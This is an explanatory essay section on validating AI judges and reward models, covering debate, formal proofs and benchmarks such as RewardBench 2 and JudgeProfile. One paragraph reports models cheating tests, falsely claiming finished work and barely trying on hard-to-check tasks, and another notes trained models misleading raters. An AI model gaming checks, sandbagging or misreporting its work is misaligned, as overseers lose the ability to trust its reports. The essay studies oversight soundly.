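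Like ordinary tests of judges, sandwiching and debate experiments need an answer key, so they favour tasks with clear-cut answers. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that his team at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress. Their best guess is that their labelled fuzzy tasks don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that rely on reasoning can't help. If so, those tasks are poor stand-ins for tasks such as planning research, where reasoning presumably does help.

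Many fuzzy conclusions also rest on a body of evidence rather than a chain of steps. Debate works best when a whole claim depends on one step that the judge can check. Suppose ten studies support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, that probability rises to at least 10%. A judge could check every study separately and find nothing wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods cannot satisfactorily handle such shared uncertainty.

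Models may also behave differently when they cannot do a task or their checkers cannot check it. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* adds that models seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check, though this is one user's impression rather than a measurement. Still, a debate experiment in which researchers tell a model to defend a wrong answer gives little practice at catching a model that has learned to hide unfinished work.

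Some unknown answers can still be checked. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues against treating "hard to verify" as a single category, and a comment on the post singles out tasks that are merely expensive to verify. For those tasks, a developer can pay to have a random sample properly checked and use it to test the judge. The developer then generalizes from the sample to the rest of the same collection, which is much safer than generalizing from exam questions to research.

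Where even that is impossible, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using either tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts don't, or research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. Both still rely on answers that people have found, but an experimenter could vary the distance between judge and model and see whether accuracy falls as it grows. A steady decline would be a good reason not to trust the method at greater distances. It would be encouraging if accuracy held steady, but that wouldn't show that the method would still work if the distance grew further.

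### Proofs with and without a computer's check

A proof is either valid or not, so research mathematics seems ideal for such tests, but checking a proof is slow. In February 2026, an OpenAI model attempted the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review, even though the experts who set the problems had already solved them.

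In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean. If each family has one main result, about 156 results have a computer-checked proof and about 216 do not.

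For the 156, Lean provides a correctness label before referees have reviewed them, as long as the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. The label doesn't cover whether a result is new or important. The other 216 have no comparable label yet. OpenAI says some unformalised results could contain issues, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports. Expert review of major results typically takes months or even years, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

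Within a day, someone found a sign error in a proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October and revised fourteen others. Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts can't be treated as an error rate, because nobody could have reviewed the whole collection in that time.

Testing a judge on the formalised results may not show how well it will do on the rest, for two reasons. First, the formalised results include almost no wrong answers. Lean can confirm a proof, but a failed attempt to formalise one may only mean that the translation is difficult. A judge that approved every manuscript would score 100% on the formalised results, so the test would also need invalid proofs from elsewhere, perhaps with planted errors. Second, the formalised results are probably not a random sample. Some fields are easier to express in Lean than others, and a gap in an argument might stall its formalisation.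 The unformalised group may therefore contain more errors, and different kinds of errors.

The release does allow a better test, because OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs. A researcher could record a judge's verdicts on the unformalised manuscripts now and score them as Lean proofs, corrections and withdrawals appear. This would test the judge on questions whose answers were unknown when it gave its verdicts. The early results would still be skewed towards the manuscripts that are easiest to settle, and some proofs might stay unresolved for years.

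### Falling back on human judgment

Without a formal proof or an answer key, a developer could ask people which answer they prefer. This is a weak fallback because people can't tell which answer is correct in these cases. If two manuscripts claim opposite results and voters can't follow either, they will vote for the one that looks more competent. Training a model for approval can make this worse, as it did in the experiments where trained models misled their raters. Bowkis and colleagues add that models may make mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to looking for, and may produce so much work that reviewers hurry.

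Defenders of human judgment can reply that a hasty vote is the wrong comparison, because developers can choose and train reviewers, give them time, and have them criticise each other's verdicts. Scientific communities also correct their mistakes. Physicists long accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, but gave the idea up after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues use the same example to show how wrong a whole field can be. They accept that physics recovered, but object that recovery takes repeated trial and error, which doesn't help if the first mistake is to deploy a dangerous system.

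Leike argues in a 2026 post that people need to build a model about as good as they are at safety research, rather than judge the work of a superintelligence. They can read and understand that model's work because it is in their own field. Such a model could then work out how to supervise stronger ones. Researchers could also have models replicate the most interesting findings many times, and tighten a rubric whenever a model finds a way around it.

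This is a reasonable defence for work at a human level, where experts can check a sample thoroughly and learn what they tend to miss. Replication is less reassuring, because copies of the same model can repeat the same mistake. Leike concedes that the argument also leaves for later the hardest case, in which people no longer understand what a model is doing. He writes that current methods would then feel like trying to improve a score on a test that people can't look at and don't fully trust.

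The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on its release of 722 AI-generated manuscripts value human judgment but don't treat it as a substitute for proof. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), their group doesn't vouch for the results. It asks laboratories to supply formal proofs wherever possible and to fund researchers who work to understand what the models have produced.

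## How can one validation set use both kinds of label?

Most developers need a judge for a mixture of requests. A program can check the answer to the cycling question, but for workout plans, people can only say which of two they prefer. A validation set for such a judge needs correctness labels, preference labels, and a rule for which label counts when the two conflict.

### Instructions, then correctness, then style

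Tan and colleagues propose a strict order in which a judge first asks whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then considers style. In their example, the question is "What is the capital of Spain?" and the true reply "1+1=2" should lose to "Barcelona", which is wrong but attempts to answer the question. They think people judge instruction following and style fairly easily, but on hard questions may put style ahead of correctness by choosing the longer or more plausible answer.

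The order works well for the cycling question. Any answer of 24 km/h beats any answer of 25, and among the answers of 24, one with an explanation beats the bare number. But this is an easy case, because the result is either right or wrong and a wrong one is useless to the student. JudgeBench's pairs also have one right and one wrong answer, so scores on it don't show whether the order makes sense in harder cases.

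Errors in longer answers vary in severity. Suppose someone asks how to prepare for a first marathon. One answer is a detailed 16-week plan that gives the race distance as 42.5 km instead of 42.2. The other is "Run a little further each week and rest before the race." The strict order ranks the second answer higher because it contains no error, although almost any runner would want the plan.

Ignoring small differences in accuracy can produce a circular ranking. Suppose answers X, Y and Z score 97, 95 and 93 for accuracy, Z is the most useful and X the least, and the judge decides on usefulness when accuracy differs by less than three points. Y then beats X and Z beats Y on usefulness, but X beats Z on accuracy. A fixed threshold between harmless and serious errors avoids this problem, though someone has to choose the threshold.

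Ranking instruction-following first causes trouble too. If the student asks for her average speed in one sentence, this rule places the incorrect reply "It is 25 km/h" above a correct reply in two sentences. According to *RewardBench 2*, it isn't clear whether a poor answer that meets a constraint is better than a good one that misses it. Harmful requests are a clearer exception, since refusing is often better than following the instruction.

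### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2*, from the Allen Institute for AI, tests several qualities separately instead of ranking them. It has 1,865 questions in six categories.

| Category | Questions | What the right answer does | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets a constraint, such as an emoji after every sentence | A program, then a manual check |
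| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct result | The models' most common answer, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate | GPT-4o with written criteria, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | Wrong answers respond to an altered question |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any of several right answers | Manual check |

Outside the Ties category, each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six category scores, so one Ties question counts nearly five times as much as one Focus question.

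The researchers considered preference votes too subjective and avoided them, but some of their labels still depend on values. One Safety question asks for a guide to building a tattoo gun at home, and a refusal is labelled as the better response. The researchers had removed several contested kinds of request from this category, but a reasonable person could still want the guide. The Factuality labels are the opinions of two models. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed, which removes many doubtful labels but not the errors that both models make.

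For instruction following, all four answers to a question come from the same model, so they should be about equally good apart from whether they follow the constraint. The researchers also dropped constraints that made the answers much worse, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. This makes the labels fairer, but it doesn't settle how to judge answers when obedience and quality conflict.

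The Ties category covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a judge has no good reason to strongly prefer red to violet. Its score has two parts. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest scores among right answers. Suppose a reward model gives red 8 points, violet 6 and brown 5. It passes the first part but fails the second, because red leads violet by two points and violet leads brown by only one. Training on these scores would push a model from "violet" to "red" more strongly than from "brown" to "violet".

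This test makes sense for answers that are equally good. It doesn't apply to the two correct cycling answers, because a judge should prefer the one with the explanation.

Among the leading models that *RewardBench 2* lists, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters had the highest average, 84.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5%. But although Gemini was 18 points worse on Focus, it was 12 points better on mathematics, so the developer of a mathematics tutor might well prefer it. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Nathan Lambert, one of the benchmark's creators, advises users to look at the dimensions that matter to them rather than at a single score.

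Newer results are hard to compare with these because researchers change the test. *EnGRICH* (2026) and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leave out Ties. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) does too, and uses only 100 questions. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each choice among four answers into three pairs. *JudgeProfile* also uses pairs, on which Kimi-K3 scores 94.4% and Gemma-4-31B 94.0%. A judge that gets 94% of such pairs right would pick the right answer out of four between 82% and 94% of the time, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same questions. These scores therefore don't show whether either judge beats the Skywork model.

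An average of six categories can also hide a large drop in one of them. *VERA* (2026) adapted an 8-billion-parameter judge using Arena preferences and another set of judgments. The judge's accuracy on Safety fell from 81.4% to 50.4%, while its accuracy on the other five categories improved. The drop in Safety lowers the average by only about five points, and the other gains offset part of that. The training had no safety objective, and Arena visitors often vote against correct refusals, which may explain the drop.

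### What judges notice and what they value

Two judges can disagree because they see different things in the answers or because they care about different things. *JudgeProfile* (September 2026) tries to separate these causes. The researchers gave 21 judges 50,013 response pairs from 17 sources, 11 with preference labels and six with labels supplied by benchmarks. Each judge chose the better answer overall. It also decided, in separate calls, which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, verbosity and final-answer correctness. The researchers then estimated how much weight each attribute had in a judge's choices:

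P(judge picks A) = s(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here s is the logistic function, as in the Arena ranking, and b is a constant. Each d is 1 if the judge consistently finds more of that attribute in A, −1 if it consistently finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no consistent verdict. Each w is the attribute's weight.

Judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout answers, but all 19 found the same answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insightfulness found the other more insightful. The judges differed over which quality matters more, so neither side is necessarily wrong.

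The 85.9% agreement is high partly because of what it excludes. It leaves out two small judges that mostly chose whichever answer came second; including them lowers it to 83.6%. It also counts only the roughly 22% of comparisons in which both judges gave a definite verdict that stayed the same when the answers were swapped. When the answers are shown in only one order, agreement falls to 69.5%, compared with about 50% by chance.

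Agreement also varied widely between attributes. When two of the 21 judges chose different winners, they agreed on verbosity 92.5% of the time, but on final-answer correctness only 66.0% of the time and on factual accuracy only 64.2%. Some of this is expected, because correctness has a large weight in most judges' choices, so judges that disagree about it will often choose different winners. When judges chose the same winner, they agreed on final-answer correctness 91.9% of the time. Still, if only one of two final answers is right and two judges disagree about which, one of them has made a mistake that changing the weights can't fix.

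When a judge and a label source prioritize attributes differently, changing the weights on those attributes can correct the difference. The researchers kept each judge's attribute verdicts unchanged, fitted new weights to three-quarters of each source's labels, and tested them on the rest. Mean agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With only 256 labels per source, reweighting did better than fine-tuning for all four judges the researchers tried.

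| Source | Kind of label | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Benchmark | 65.1% | 94.4% |
| Nectar | AI preference | 64.5% | 75.1% |
| PPE, correctness half | Benchmark | 66.6% | 74.5% |
| PPE, preference half | Human preference | 63.8% | 65.8% |
| JudgeBench | Benchmark | 73.2% | 70.9% |

A higher score after refitting means that the judge reproduces a source's labels better, whether or not those labels identify better answers. RM-Bench is the clearest example. The full test varies style and correctness separately, but every pair in *JudgeProfile*'s sample has a plain right answer and an elaborate wrong one. Weights that penalise length and formatting therefore nearly always match the label, but would probably fail when the right answer is the elaborate one. Without RM-Bench, the average gain from refitting is 4.0 points instead of 5.5.

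Choosing the more verbose answer matches 79% of Nectar's labels but only 27% of those in PPE's correctness half. Refitting raises agreement with both, although longer and shorter answers can't both be better in general. If a source's labels consistently favored flattery, refitting would probably raise agreement with those too.

On JudgeBench, refitting lowered accuracy on average, and Kimi-K3 fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. A strong judge probably finds the right answer by working through the problem, and a weighted sum of attributes can lose that result. The fit also estimated 87 weights from only 463 labelled pairs.

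### A report card by group

A validation set can use both kinds of label if it records, for each pair of answers, whether each answer is right and, separately, which one people prefer. Researchers can then sort the pairs into groups and choose the right kind of label for each group. The fourth column of the invented report card below shows how often an independent second check confirms the label.

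| Group | Pairs | Label used | Second check agrees | Judge agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer wrong | 200 | Correctness | 98% | 60% |
| Both answers right | 300 | Preference | 82% | 80% |
| No check possible | 500 | Preference | 80% | 78% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | Mixed | | 75% |

This judge predicts people's preferences about as well as another person would, but it picks the wrong answer in 80 of the 200 pairs where one answer is wrong. The 75% average doesn't show this, because a second judge that scored 90%, 70% and 72% on the three groups would have the same average but pick the wrong answer in only 20 of those pairs.

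The average also depends on how many pairs the researchers put in each group. If 600 pairs had one wrong answer and the other groups had 200 each, the first judge would average 67.6% and the second 82.4%, though neither judge would have changed.

Published tables have the same problem. *Diffusion Reward Models* lists six scores for each reward model and averages them. InternLM2-7B, Eurus-RM-7B and Starling-RM-34B all average between 61.6% and 61.9%, but they score 53.4%, 58.1% and 45.5% on RewardBench 2.

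Splitting the first group by style, as RM-Bench does, would also show how much of the 60% comes from following the presentation.

Small groups give imprecise scores. With 200 pairs, the 60% has a margin of error of about seven points, and reducing that to three points would take about 1,000 pairs. A developer may therefore need to collect more pairs with a wrong answer than would occur in real use. This is fine if each group has its own score, and anyone who needs an overall estimate can weight the groups by how common they are in practice.

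The marathon answers are hard to place in this scheme. One is a useful plan that gives a wrong distance, and the other is a single vague sentence. A correctness label would reward a judge for choosing the vague sentence. Researchers could tell raters about the error and then ask which answer they would choose. If the raters still choose the plan, the error is harmless for this purpose and the pair belongs with the preference labels.

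Pairs with two wrong answers need a separate test, in which the judge should reject both.

A developer can then set a minimum for each group. For a homework tutor, she might require 90% accuracy on pairs with one wrong answer, then choose the passing judge that most often picks the better of two correct explanations. This keeps Tan and colleagues' priority for correctness when she chooses a judge, without letting a trivial slip decide every comparison between answers.
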